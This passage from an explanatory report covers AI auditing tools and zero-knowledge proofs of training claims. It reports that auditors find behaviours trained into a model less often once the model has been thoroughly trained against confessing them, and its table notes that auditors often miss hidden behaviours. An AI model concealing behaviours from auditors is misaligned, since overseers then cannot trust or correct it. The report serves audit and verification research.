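How well the tools worked depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. Investigations using the best tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tools helped much less when it had learned from example conversations, and most of the improvement disappeared with the more thorough training against confession. A test result is therefore easier to interpret alongside evidence about training. A developer that proved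 what was in its data could let an auditor use a classifier to search that data for such conversations, even if questioning the model would never reveal them.

Keeping the weights secret hindered the auditor less than one might expect. Tools that read the model's internal calculations helped with some models, but the agent did best with tools that only put text into the model and read its output. The best of these needed more control over the input than an ordinary chat window allows, so a developer that wants a credible audit has to give the auditor more access than its public product provides.

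### Eleven claims and whether anyone can prove them

In this table, "small scale" means models far smaller than a current frontier assistant, or short pieces of work on larger ones. The section on zero-knowledge proofs gives the resources needed to scale up to full training runs.

| Claim | Can the developer prove it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The safety loss had a weight of 0.5 at every step | Now, at small scale | Existing proofs cover every update of networks with about 10 million weights, and a second loss term can add little work |
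| Half of the training examples came from the safety set | Now, at small scale | ZkAudit proves training and then computes statistics on the same committed data |
| The safety loss really counted half as much as the helpfulness loss | In principle | One proof has to join the loss weights, the data share, the averaging rule and the scale of each loss |
| Reinforcement learning used the declared rewards, weights and normalisation | In principle | Researchers have proved reward scores, but not the sampling of answers together with the update |
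| No undeclared data or steps shaped the model | In principle | The proof has to cover every step from a public random start, and the declared data may still contain disguised material |
| The model's average safety loss on these texts is 0.444 | Now, at small scale | Full proofs exist for small models, and measurements of the main operations extend to 13 billion weights |
| This customer's answer came from the tested model | Now, at small scale | A proof of the answer uses the same commitment as the test |
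| Safety training raised the helpfulness loss by 0.111 | Now, at small scale | The developer can train a reference model, prove both runs and compare the scores |
| No other recipe would have done better on both goals | No | The proof would have to cover every model that anyone could have trained |
| The assistant has no harmful behaviour outside the tests | No | A test covers only its own inputs, and auditors often miss behaviours that someone has hidden |
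| A weight of 0.5 strikes the right balance | No | This is a judgement about what matters, and no calculation settles it |
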